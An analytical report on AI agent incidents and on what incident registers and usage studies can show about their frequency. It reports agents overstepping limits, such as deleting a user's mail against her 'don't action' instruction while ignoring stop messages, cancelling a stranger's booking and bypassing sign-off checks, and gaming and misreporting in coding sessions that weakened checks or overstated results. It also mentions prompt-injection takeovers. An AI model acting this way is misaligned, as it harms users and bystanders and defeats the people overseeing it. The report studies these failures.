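Disclosure depends heavily on who is involved. SaaStr's *A Great Year with Our 20 AI Agents but a Rough Week* describes four agent incidents in one week at a single company. In one, a sales agent started its own experiment with different offers and gave away free tickets. SaaStr says that none of the four was a disaster and that it resolved most of them with the vendor. Problems resolved that way would normally never become public, but SaaStr's founder is Jason Lemkin, who also publicised the Replit deletion. Kumar and colleagues note that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in their registry because they disclose more, and that searching public sources cannot reveal how many events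 went undisclosed.

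## What do the incidents have in common?

Most accounts of these incidents describe only the outcome. Summer Yue's is more useful for finding causes, because her screenshot shows the agent's commands and her attempts to stop it minute by minute.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. She first tried it on a "toy inbox" of unimportant mail, where it worked well for weeks. In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, she gave the agent her personal inbox while it was archiving old mail from some of her other accounts. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

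The agent started deleting anyway. Willison describes the screenshot as including a command labelled "Nuclear option", meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands kept running. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

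Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction. Her account is consistent with OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, which describes how the program summarises the older turns of a conversation and keeps recent messages intact. This puts early instructions most at risk. The toy inbox may never have produced a record long enough to trigger compaction.

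Compaction may be only part of the cause. Losing "don't action" would have removed a prohibition, but the agent had still been asked only for suggestions, so something else must have led it to delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but didn't know whether she had missed one. A leftover instruction could have prompted the deletions, as could the archiving job the agent was already doing on her other accounts. OpenClaw saves each compacted summary in the session transcript, so Yue could check whether her instruction survived, but the published accounts don't quote the summary.

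When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The reply doesn't necessarily contradict her explanation, because her question mentioned the instruction and the model could have agreed without any earlier record of it.

The evidence about the ignored stop messages is better. A day or so after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more phrases as commands to halt the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the three orders she had typed. The release notes don't mention her, but the Openclaw Newsletter covered the release and the news about her inbox in the same issue, and the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The version she was using had probably treated her orders as ordinary chat. Even the new version halts only if the phrase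 is the whole message, and the notes don't list her third order, "Stop don't do anything".

Sources disagree on how much mail Yue lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says that it deleted hundreds, and classes this as actual harm to property. The research paper *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 200 were "irreversibly deleted". "Irreversibly" is probably too strong, because the agent said that it had trashed and archived the mail, and the command in the screenshot also refers to trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of them.

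### Following the chain of causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating incidents like this one. They borrow from aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. For agents, they look for three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** stay the same each time someone uses the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and the harness code, which the paper calls scaffolding.
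- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but the framework treats them as results of the other two kinds of cause.

In Yue's case, the problem began with the context. Her instruction was clear, but the agent received it during another job that involved moving mail, and possibly alongside a forgotten instruction to be proactive. Ezell and colleagues list conflicting instructions as a contextual factor. The tools also contributed, because the agent could delete mail when it only needed to read it to suggest what to delete. So did the information it had to process, an inbox far larger than the one in the trial.

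The large inbox triggered a system factor, because the harness compacted the record and, by Yue's account, removed the one line that prohibited action. The model then made a cognitive error by requesting deletions instead of listing suggestions. Under the framework, this is a decision-making error because the agent lost track of its goal. But if the harness had already removed the instruction, the model could hardly have followed it. Finally, the harness apparently didn't recognise her orders to stop.

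Most of this chain lies outside the model. The classification is still uncertain on one important point, which is whether Yue's stop messages reached the model during the run. If they didn't, the fault was in the harness. If they did and the model kept requesting deletions, it also made a cognitive error. The screenshot would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a log of what the harness sent to the model.

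Ezell and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the framework to the Copilot email leak. They could say only that the assistant "may have" failed to distinguish hidden commands from trusted requests, or may have recognised them and complied anyway. They argue that developers should keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools for investigators. Their paper contains no collection of incidents, so it can suggest where to look for a cause but can't show which causes are common.

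### Patterns in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 entries from two public registers, the AI Incident Database and a similar one called AIAAIC, for incidents involving agents. They checked 950 candidates against the linked reports and kept 695. For each one, they asked what had broken down between the agent and the people who used or encountered it.

The researchers sorted the answers into 12 failure modes, and an incident can belong to several. Some modes occur while the agent is working. For example, the agent may go beyond what the user thought they had delegated, which the paper calls a boundary violation. Other modes concern what happens after an error. In Yue's case, an attempt to stop the agent failed, and in the Melbourne gym case, nobody could repair the harm. A few modes develop over time, such as when permissions granted for one purpose carry over to another.

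The collection is much broader than the cases in this report. In 453 of the 695 incidents a person took part at each step, and many of these involve chatbots. The paper classes the other 242 as high autonomy, but even these include a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot. The collection is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged. At that rate the search missed about 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all those that belonged. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, which suggests that the categories are more reliable than the counts.

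Boundary violations are the most common mode, with 261 incidents. They account for 38% of incidents at both low autonomy (170 of 453) and high autonomy (91 of 242). The two levels differ most in how often people saw a problem but had no time to prevent its effects. That happened in 6 low-autonomy incidents (about 1%) and 54 high-autonomy ones (22%).

The percentages reflect what journalists reported, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences. The contrast is also partly to be expected, because a system that acts between a person's check-ins leaves less time to intervene. But it does fit the individual cases. A chatbot can also do something its user didn't ask for, but the user can often discard the result.

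Wang and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends less on the model's competence than on how the agent is set up: how much it does between check-ins, whether a person is involved before the important step, and whether anyone can undo the result. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent that could only report back would have produced a list.

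The example supports their point about set-up, but it doesn't show that the model matters less. A better model might have understood that "find" doesn't mean "buy". Testing this would require running different models in the same set-up, and incident records don't include such comparisons.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Not reported" means that the published accounts leave the point open.

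| Case | Authority granted | Action nobody approved | Time to detection | Who noticed | Reversible? | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Personal email | Deleting mail | Minutes | User, watching | Probably, mostly | User |
| Boyd's messages | iMessage | Sending over 500 messages | Not reported | User | No | User, his wife and contacts |
| Instinct's email | Email account | Sending an email | Not reported | User | No | User, slightly |
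| Manchester catering order | Email | Ordering £1,426 of food | Not reported | Apparently the organisers | Not reported | Organisers or caterer |
| Melbourne gym | Booking classes | Cancelling a stranger's place | Almost at once | User, told by the agent | Not by the agent | Another gym member |
| Muse and the keyboard | Marketplace account | Giving out an address | Hours | User, told by the agent | No | User and buyer |
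| DN42 servers | Full AWS access | Renting large servers | About a day | User, from a card charge | Bill partly reduced | User |
| Albergotti's top-ups | Codex with automatic payment | Repeating paid work | Days or weeks | User, from the charges | No refund | User |
| $453 Codex scripts | Folder containing API keys | Using a metered service | Not reported | User, from the billing page | Not reported | User |
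| Meta forum reply | Internal forum | Posting an answer | Under two hours | Apparently Meta staff | Access closed, but not the exposure | Meta, and possibly its users |
| Medicare portal | Web access for research | Retrieving non-public data | Up to eight weeks | OpenAI, from its own records | No | Services Australia |

The delays were longest when the effects appeared where nobody was looking, such as a card account or another organisation's server. The true delays are probably longer, because the table can't include cases that nobody noticed.

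In about half of the cases, the agent harmed or inconvenienced someone other than its user. Similarly, in the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the person harmed often had no way to see or control the agent.

### Do they share a cause?

The most obvious candidate for a common factor is that the agents had more authority than their tasks required. Yue's agent could delete mail when it only needed to read it, and the DN42 agent could rent any server on AWS. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token that, according to Wang and colleagues, the company had for managing internet domains.

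The keyboard sale doesn't fit the pattern, because Muse needed the address to arrange a pickup. The gym case fits only with some adjustment. Bird couldn't have delegated the right to cancel other members' places, because he didn't have it. His agent could cancel them because the booking software didn't check who was cancelling. It is therefore more useful to compare the task with everything the agent can access, which may be more than its user has granted or even has.

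Broad authority makes harm possible, but it doesn't explain why an agent fails on one day and not another. Yue's agent had presumably been able to delete mail from the toy inbox for weeks without doing any damage, so something else must have triggered the harm.

A second explanation, that agents take their goals too literally, fits only some of the incidents. It fits the DN42 agent, which planned to scan a huge network at enormous speed, and Bird's agent, which answered a question by cancelling a real booking. But Yue's agent would have done no harm if it had taken her words literally. Operator bought eggs when asked only to find them, and no literal reading of Boyd's request for a news digest calls for 500 messages.

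Some of the agents did too much of what their instructions said, and others did too little. Both mistakes can be described afterwards as misreading the goal, but that description doesn't help predict which one an agent will make, and these cases show no pattern that would.

Limits stated only in words are a better candidate for what the incidents have in common. Yue's instruction, the code freeze in the Replit case and the physician's safety rules for Antigravity were all text in a prompt. Wang and colleagues describe such text as requests that the agent weighs against other requests.

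In several cases, though, nobody had stated the relevant limit. The developer in the $453 case hadn't mentioned the metered API, and Robb didn't tell Muse to check with him until after the buyer's visit. Limits set outside the prompt can also fail. The same developer's July bill exceeded the $600 monthly limit set with OpenAI. At Amazon, production changes normally required two people to sign off, but Wang and colleagues report that the coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the check. Amazon blames a misconfigured role.

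The errors were often discovered late, by the victim or from a card statement, but not always. Late detection can't cause an error, though it affects the size of the loss. Albergotti's agent repeated a small mistake until it had cost him nearly $500, and he could have stopped it at $5 if he had been watching. Yue was watching her agent but couldn't stop it from her phone. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds, so seeing the error immediately wouldn't have helped.

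None of these causes appears in every case. In all of them, software took a consequential action without an effective check, but this is not a finding, because the definition of these incidents already requires an unapproved action. The causes also combine differently from case to case. In Yue's case, an instruction was lost and the agent had too much access. In the keyboard sale, the access was appropriate, but a decision about the buyer was missing.

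### Ordinary errors or a new kind of failure?

Headlines tend to suggest that something new has happened. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* is typical, though most of the known chain of events in Yue's case involves software settings. The word "rogue" also directs blame towards the agent and away from the people who built the stop command and granted the access. Fortune (2026) discussed Yue's case under the label "accountability laundering".

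These incidents are arguably ordinary automation errors. Wang and colleagues include one that the AI Incident Database dates to 2018, well before today's agents. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake, at substantial cost, even as staff tried to stop it. What happened to Yue was broadly similar. Repeated retries, forgotten permissions and programs that work on small tests but fail on real data are familiar software problems.

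In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the better a system performs, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Yue gave almost the same explanation when she said that weeks of success had made her overconfident.

Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure modes at both levels of autonomy. This gives limited support to the idea that agents fail in the same ways as simpler systems, because the researchers developed the categories from a collection dominated by low-autonomy incidents. They acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

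The counterargument is that an agent chooses its own means. The telecommunications bot repeated a job that its makers had given it, so they could have foreseen the kind of mistake, if not its scale. Nobody told Bird's agent to cancel other people's bookings, but it worked out that the software allowed this and did it. The Codex agent wrote new programs that used a key it had found, and the OpenAI agent created a test file on a government server while researching health spending.

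Conventional programs also surprise their makers, but agents differ in how they respond to obstacles. A faulty script usually stops or repeats itself because it has no other method to try. An agent can use whatever tools and access keys are available to put together a working method that nobody considered.

A reasonable way to separate the cases is by whether someone who knew the task and the tools could have predicted the kind of action. Boyd's messages and Albergotti's charges were predictable in this sense, since both agents apparently did an expected thing far too many times. Yue's case was mostly predictable too, because deleting mail is an obvious risk for an agent with access to an inbox, even though the model composed the particular commands itself.

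The gym cancellation, the Codex scripts and the Medicare intrusion would have been much harder to name. The blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh might belong with them, but the evidence is weaker. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that a person in full control of a bot could easily prompt it to do the same.

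So neither view covers all the cases. Most of the losses from repetition and excessive access have ordinary causes, and the agent mainly adds to them by acting faster and in more places than its user can watch. A smaller group of cases can't be explained without the agent's choice of means, and these are harder to prevent by testing. A trial on a full-sized inbox might well have revealed Yue's problem, but Bird could not have learned from his agent's earlier errands that it might cancel a stranger's place to test a gym's software.

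## What do the incident registers count, and what can they not show?

Single cases can show how agents fail, but not how often. Public incident registers don't measure that either, because their totals depend on what people reported and where the compilers looked. Those totals differ widely. The Agent Incident Registry had 487 records in September 2026, while the AI Incident Database had issued more than 1,600 incident numbers by the end of July, and the OECD's monitor adds entries every day.

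### How the Agent Incident Registry was built

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate records, merged 115 duplicate reports of the same events, and froze the remaining 487 on 5 September 2026 for analysis.

Each record covers one event or campaign, whatever its size. An agent that emailed 50,000 strangers would get one record, the same as an agent that emailed five. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check would catch slips, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

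The registry groups events by how they became known. The table gives figures for the whole registry and for the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, itself acted.

| How the event came to light | All records | With realized harm | Generative agent acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
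| Vulnerability reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This share depends partly on how many vulnerability reports and demonstrations researchers publish, so it can't show how often agent failures hurt someone. Such reports and demonstrations make up 242 of the records and rarely involve harm, because researchers usually find the flaw before anyone suffers from it. Harm occurred in 78 of the other 94 records, or 83%. If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the overall share would have dropped to about 19%, with no change in the damage agents did.

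The share of records with realized harm also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. One independent research site, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding it raises the share to 31%. The ten largest sources supplied just over half of the records but only 14 of the 81 harms, and excluding all ten raises the share to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts estimates how often failures occur, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works. Public sources seldom record safeguards that worked. The researchers also acknowledge a conflict of interest in collecting and labelling the records, because their employer works in agent security. This could lead them to include more incidents or label them more harshly. Outsiders can check each record against its quoted source, but a planned correction process independent of the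 employer was not yet running when the data were frozen.

### The nearest count to this kind of incident

The catalogue contains 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused actual harm. Many of the 92 do not involve language models. An AI agent itself took the consequential action in 82 of them, but only 38 of those 82 involved a generative system. The other 44 match the number of autonomous physical machines in the catalogue.

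The 38 records, 34 of which involve actual harm, are the closest published count of the incidents described here. In each of the 34, a generative system acted, no attacker triggered the event and a real party suffered a consequence. These criteria don't cover whether anyone approved the action. One of the 34 involved a system with an explicit confirmation step, so by the registry's labels at most 33 match the incidents described here.

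Even these 34 records include other kinds of harm. The mechanisms that Kumar and colleagues list for no-adversary failures include destructive commands as well as unrequested publication. A deleted database is a serious loss, but it isn't an unwanted message, an unexpected bill or a disclosure of personal data. Too few sources give the financial loss for the researchers to analyse it, so the records can't be sorted that way. Few sources say what authority the agents had or whether anyone could reverse the result. The registry has no information on the level of tool access for any of its 487 records.

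Some relevant cases probably fall outside the 38. The Meta forum reply, for instance, could be among the records where a person acted on a model's output.

The count is still evidence that agents also cause harm without an attacker. Of the 81 realized harms in which a generative agent acted, 34 had no adversary. Kumar and colleagues compare their catalogue with InjecAgent, a test suite that combines 17 user tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Every case contains an attacker's planted instruction, so an agent could pass all of them and still order £1,426 of catering that nobody approved.

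### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

Among the 336 records, the share involving realized harm was 8% for both assistants and systems that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The mix of records also changes from one level to the next, so the increase may not be due only to the agents' greater freedom.

The table separates "field events", meaning attacks in the wild and failures with no adversary, from other records. The last column shows the harm expected if autonomy made no difference within each kind of record. It applies a rate of 83% to field events and 1.2% to vulnerability reports and demonstrations at every level of autonomy.

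| Autonomy | Records | Field events | Observed harm | Expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 7 (8%) | 8% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 2 | 2 (8%) | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 | 40 (24%) | 26% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 32 (54%) | 47% |

Differences in the mix of record types alone produce most of the rise. Nearly all records about assistants are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, whereas more than half of those about fully autonomous systems are field events. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They caution that the group needing approval contains too few field events for a precise adjustment.

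This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. Fully autonomous systems may appear in more field events because they cause more trouble in the field. If so, adjusting for the mix would hide a real effect. It is also possible that researchers find assistants easier to test, or that journalists prefer stories about machines acting alone. Readers can't tell from the registry which explanation is right, because it has no matched comparison, such as the same agent doing the same tasks with and without a confirmation step. It also doesn't record the number of runs or users, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

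### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of events than Kumar and colleagues' registry. It accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, from deepfake scams to car crashes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents the database added between May and July. Only 11 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That group includes Summer Yue's inbox and the Meta forum reply, but also a ransomware operator and a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition.

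Atherton, an editor of the database, explains that such groups partly reflect what he chose to research. He searched local coverage in Kosovo and worked backwards after seeing reports of manipulated media around its election. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, judging by their titles, more than the whole group that contains agents. This difference does not show that AI causes more trouble in Kosovo than agents cause in the rest of the world.

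Counting new entries by month can also misdate incidents. Yue's agent deleted her mail in February 2026, but the AI Incident Database created the entry on 18 June, so her case would be counted in June.

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) used the database to study whether anyone had stopped harmful AI systems. He took a snapshot from May 2026 with 1,480 incidents and used 80 to develop his method. Two language models from different companies independently labelled the other 1,400, and he resolved their disagreements by rules and his own judgment. After removing incidents in which AI was incidental, he had 1,213.

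Only 120 of these involved agentic systems, and 81 of the 120 caused physical harm. Perez's definition covers any system that pursues an objective over several steps with limited supervision, so it includes self-driving cars and a security robot that ran into a child. The remaining 39 are the only agentic incidents in which the main harm could have been a bill, a message or a leak. The median incident in the snapshot dates from 2024, before most of the personal assistants described here existed.

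The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition used. Wang and colleagues' count of high-autonomy incidents, drawn partly from the same database, is twice Perez's figure, but that doesn't mean either of them miscounted.

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. This figure does not measure how often stop buttons fail, because his rules do not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. An email like the one Instinct sent from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account would therefore count as unstopped, even though she disconnected the assistant afterwards. The database also contains mostly things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include cases where a stop prevented harm.

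In this collection, people stopped agentic systems in 32% of cases and non-agentic systems in 18%. Where a stop would have been possible but didn't happen, legal authority was usually what was missing. For agentic systems, however, it was technical capacity in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the figure is less relevant to Yue's unheeded commands than it may seem.

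The autonomy labels are also among the least reliable in the study. Perez reports that the two models agreed on them less often than on what had stopped a system. He rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which both models had agreed and relabelled five. The sample is too small and selective to give an error rate for the whole study, but it shows that agreement between two models is weak evidence that a label is correct.

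Other analyses of the database add no new incidents. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker uses language models to sort the database's existing records into categories. The tracker's charts therefore draw on the same reports as the database's counts and would share any gaps in them.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor depends even more on automation. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event. Language models then decide whether each AI-related group describes an incident, a hazard or neither, and write its title, summary and labels. The OECD does not verify the articles and says the results are probably only a subset of all incidents. Its description gives two different figures for new entries,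 about 10 a day and about 30 a day.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A second check compares new summaries with older ones, but it doesn't always catch duplicates.

Yue's case seems to appear in two of the monitor's entries. The first, from 23 February 2026, covers only her emails. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* draws on articles from 28 February onwards and again describes deleted emails that required an emergency intervention. It combines them with deleted files on a hard drive, add-ons that stole data, and ClawJacked, a flaw that let malicious websites take over an agent. One of the attached articles is about OpenClaw in robots, and the monitor labels it as a case where no harm had occurred.

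Two other OECD entries also report data loss. *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption* mentions unauthorized deletion, as well as service outages after an update. *Security Incidents and Warnings Over OpenClaw AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (2026), from May, lists data loss, password theft and malware. Neither summary names Yue, so they could refer to her deletion again or to other deletions.

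A count of the monitor's OpenClaw entries would therefore include one story at least twice and treat several unrelated problems as one incident. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for Yue, based on one news report. This is tidier, but the entry took almost four months to appear.

### From a count to a rate

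An incident must pass through six stages to appear in a public register, according to an appendix to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026): someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause and keeps a record, the record reaches a person who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the event fits the database's scope. Losses compound across these stages. If, hypothetically, half of the incidents reaching each stage got through it, one in 64 would appear in the register. If 80% did, about one in four would.

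According to the same framework, registers are likely to favour dramatic, novel harms to well-resourced, vocal people who speak English. The cases here fit that description closely, as they involve a venture investor, a director at Meta, a software engineer and a technology editor. The gym member in Melbourne who lost a place on a waiting list is known only because the agent's owner told the story.

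Incidents involving large companies are also easier to notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. It also notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A company's rank reflects how many users it has and how much attention it gets, as well as how safe its products are.

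Turning a count into a rate requires two numbers that the registers don't have. If *N* is the number of incidents in a register, *s* the share of all incidents that reach it and *D* the number of users or runs, then

rate = *N* / (*s* × *D*)

The table applies this to the 34 harms that involved no adversary. That count is the only real figure, and the reporting shares and denominators are invented to show how much they affect the results. The user columns assume that every incident affected a different person.

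| Share that reaches the register | Incidents implied | With 1 million users | With 50 million users | With 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 1% | 3,400 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | 1 in 29 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 29,000 |

The same 34 records are compatible with harm to one user in 29 or one in 150,000, depending on how many people used the agents. Many people would accept the lower rate for a useful product, but the higher one would be a scandal. The risk looks smaller still when measured per run, because one user may start thousands of runs. Someone deciding whether to connect an email account to an agent probably cares about the risk per user over a year, while an engineer comparing two versions would want the risk per run.

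Register counts alone also can't show whether incidents are becoming more common per user, because the number of users and the share of incidents reported can both change. Suppose reports rise from 10 to 30 in a year while users grow from 1 million to 10 million. If 1% of incidents are reported in both years, the number of incidents per user falls by 70%. If the share reported drops from 1% to 0.3%, the number per user stays the same, and if the share drops to 0.1%, the number per user triples.

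The share of incidents that get reported probably does change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI increases the number of reports even if nothing else changes, but individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger, though it measures neither. If that is right, Stanton's single unwanted email made the news partly because such assistants were new, and the same email might not be reported a few years later.

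The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor is rising, but that their share of all AI-related news events is stable. The stable share is a good reason not to treat the rising count as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. But it doesn't show that the risk to users is stable, because news about AI can grow faster or more slowly than its use.

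Better reporting would help fill in the missing incidents, but it wouldn't show how much agents are used overall, which is needed to calculate how often incidents happen. NASA runs a long-established confidential reporting system for aviation, yet Kumar and colleagues point out that even its reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. Legal reporting duties are also unlikely to capture many of these cases, because their thresholds are generally far above an unwanted email or a $500 bill.

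The companies that run agents can count runs and log near misses, such as a purchase that a confirmation step blocked. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most direct way to find the denominators is to work with these companies to get their private audit data. Published usage data can help, but a company's user count would have to be matched with incidents from the same product and period, and the 34 records come from many products and several years.

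## What do usage data, surveys and tests say about frequency?

Anthropic has published some of the usage figures that incident registers lack. Other researchers have examined recorded sessions, searched social media for complaints, or run tests. Where these sources report percentages, the denominators differ, ranging from tool calls to social media posts. None of the studies below gives a rate of unwanted messages, bills or disclosures per assistant user.

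### Anthropic's tool calls

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Its model Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way.

These figures measure how often agents took actions that could do lasting damage, whether or not they did any. The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls, and customers presumably wanted most of those emails sent. If people supervised irreversible actions as closely as other actions, 27% of the irreversible ones would have had no human involved, or about one in 460 of all calls. The true share of calls that were both irreversible and unsupervised could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

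The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Having a human in the loop also doesn't mean that someone approved the particular action. In Claude Code, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Unsupervised actions are therefore routine, and counting them would be a poor measure of harm.

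The sample also leans towards programming, which accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than one that books a table. Everyday harms are also easy to miss on Anthropic's risk scale, which runs from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10. Claude gave agents that automatically send meeting reminders an average of 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. The low risk score seems fair for a reminder, but an unwanted email like the one sent from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account would probably score about the same.

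A low rate per call can mean a much higher rate per task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. The actual figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain jobs. Anthropic can't calculate the actual figure for its API customers because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions.

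It can do this for Claude Code, where it also records interruptions. New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Multiplying these figures suggests that users stop the agent for such reasons in roughly 1% of turns. Only some of those turns involve an agent doing too much, and the figure leaves out cases where nobody was watching to interrupt, which matter most here.

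### Misconduct in recorded coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, comes closer to showing how often agents take unapproved actions in real use. Transluce had a language model review 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. In 1.9% of the public sessions, the agent seriously weakened a check on its work without permission, for example by merging unreviewed code into a project's main version. In 1.8%, it seriously overstated what it had done or verified.

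Almost half of the serious cases of weakened checks came from one user, whose sessions may have contained unusually explicit review rules. Excluding that user would lower the rate from 1.9% of all sessions to roughly 1%. But many sessions had no check to weaken, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher. If half of all sessions had one, for example, the 1.9% rate would become 3.8% among those sessions.

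Transluce counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had significant consequences, so some severe cases harmed nobody. Its figures also depend on a model's judgment, although the researchers checked samples by hand and had a second model challenge the severe verdicts while they refined the instructions. People who let others publish their coding sessions may not be typical users.

Despite these problems, the 1–2% figure is useful because nobody designed these sessions to make an agent misbehave. It applies to programming, where agents constantly encounter review rules. Someone who asks an assistant to find a plumber gives it fewer rules to break, but may also have no reviewer to catch a mistake. Complaints and surveys also miss failures that agents report as successes, because users who believe those reports don't know there is a problem to mention.

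### Surveys of firms

A survey of firms divides the number that report an incident by the number that answered. The result depends heavily on how much each firm uses agents. If a share *r* of runs goes wrong and a firm makes *n* runs in a year, the chance that it has at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, about 1% of firms with 100 runs a year would have an incident that year, compared with 10% of those with 1,000 runs and 63% of those with 10,000. Most firms could therefore have had an agent incident even if the risk per run is very low. The share of firms with an incident would also rise every year as firms used agents more, even if the agents became somewhat safer.

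The wording of the question can matter just as much. The question "Has your organisation experienced an incident involving an AI agent?" could cover a deleted database, a misdirected email, or a purchase that a confirmation step blocked. If there were ten near misses like the blocked purchase for every harmful run, the share of firms with 1,000 runs that could truthfully answer yes would rise from 10% to 67%. The survey would then count evidence that the safeguard worked together with the failures.

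A yes-or-no question also misses repeated incidents. SaaStr, which described four agent incidents in one week, would count once, the same as a firm that had one incident all year. A sponsor that sells agent security benefits from a broad question and a high percentage. A survey is much more informative if its publisher provides the exact question, separates harm from near misses and records how many times each firm ran its agents. Even then, firms can report only the incidents their staff noticed.

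### Misbehaviour that users post online

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for incidents that never reach the news. They collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

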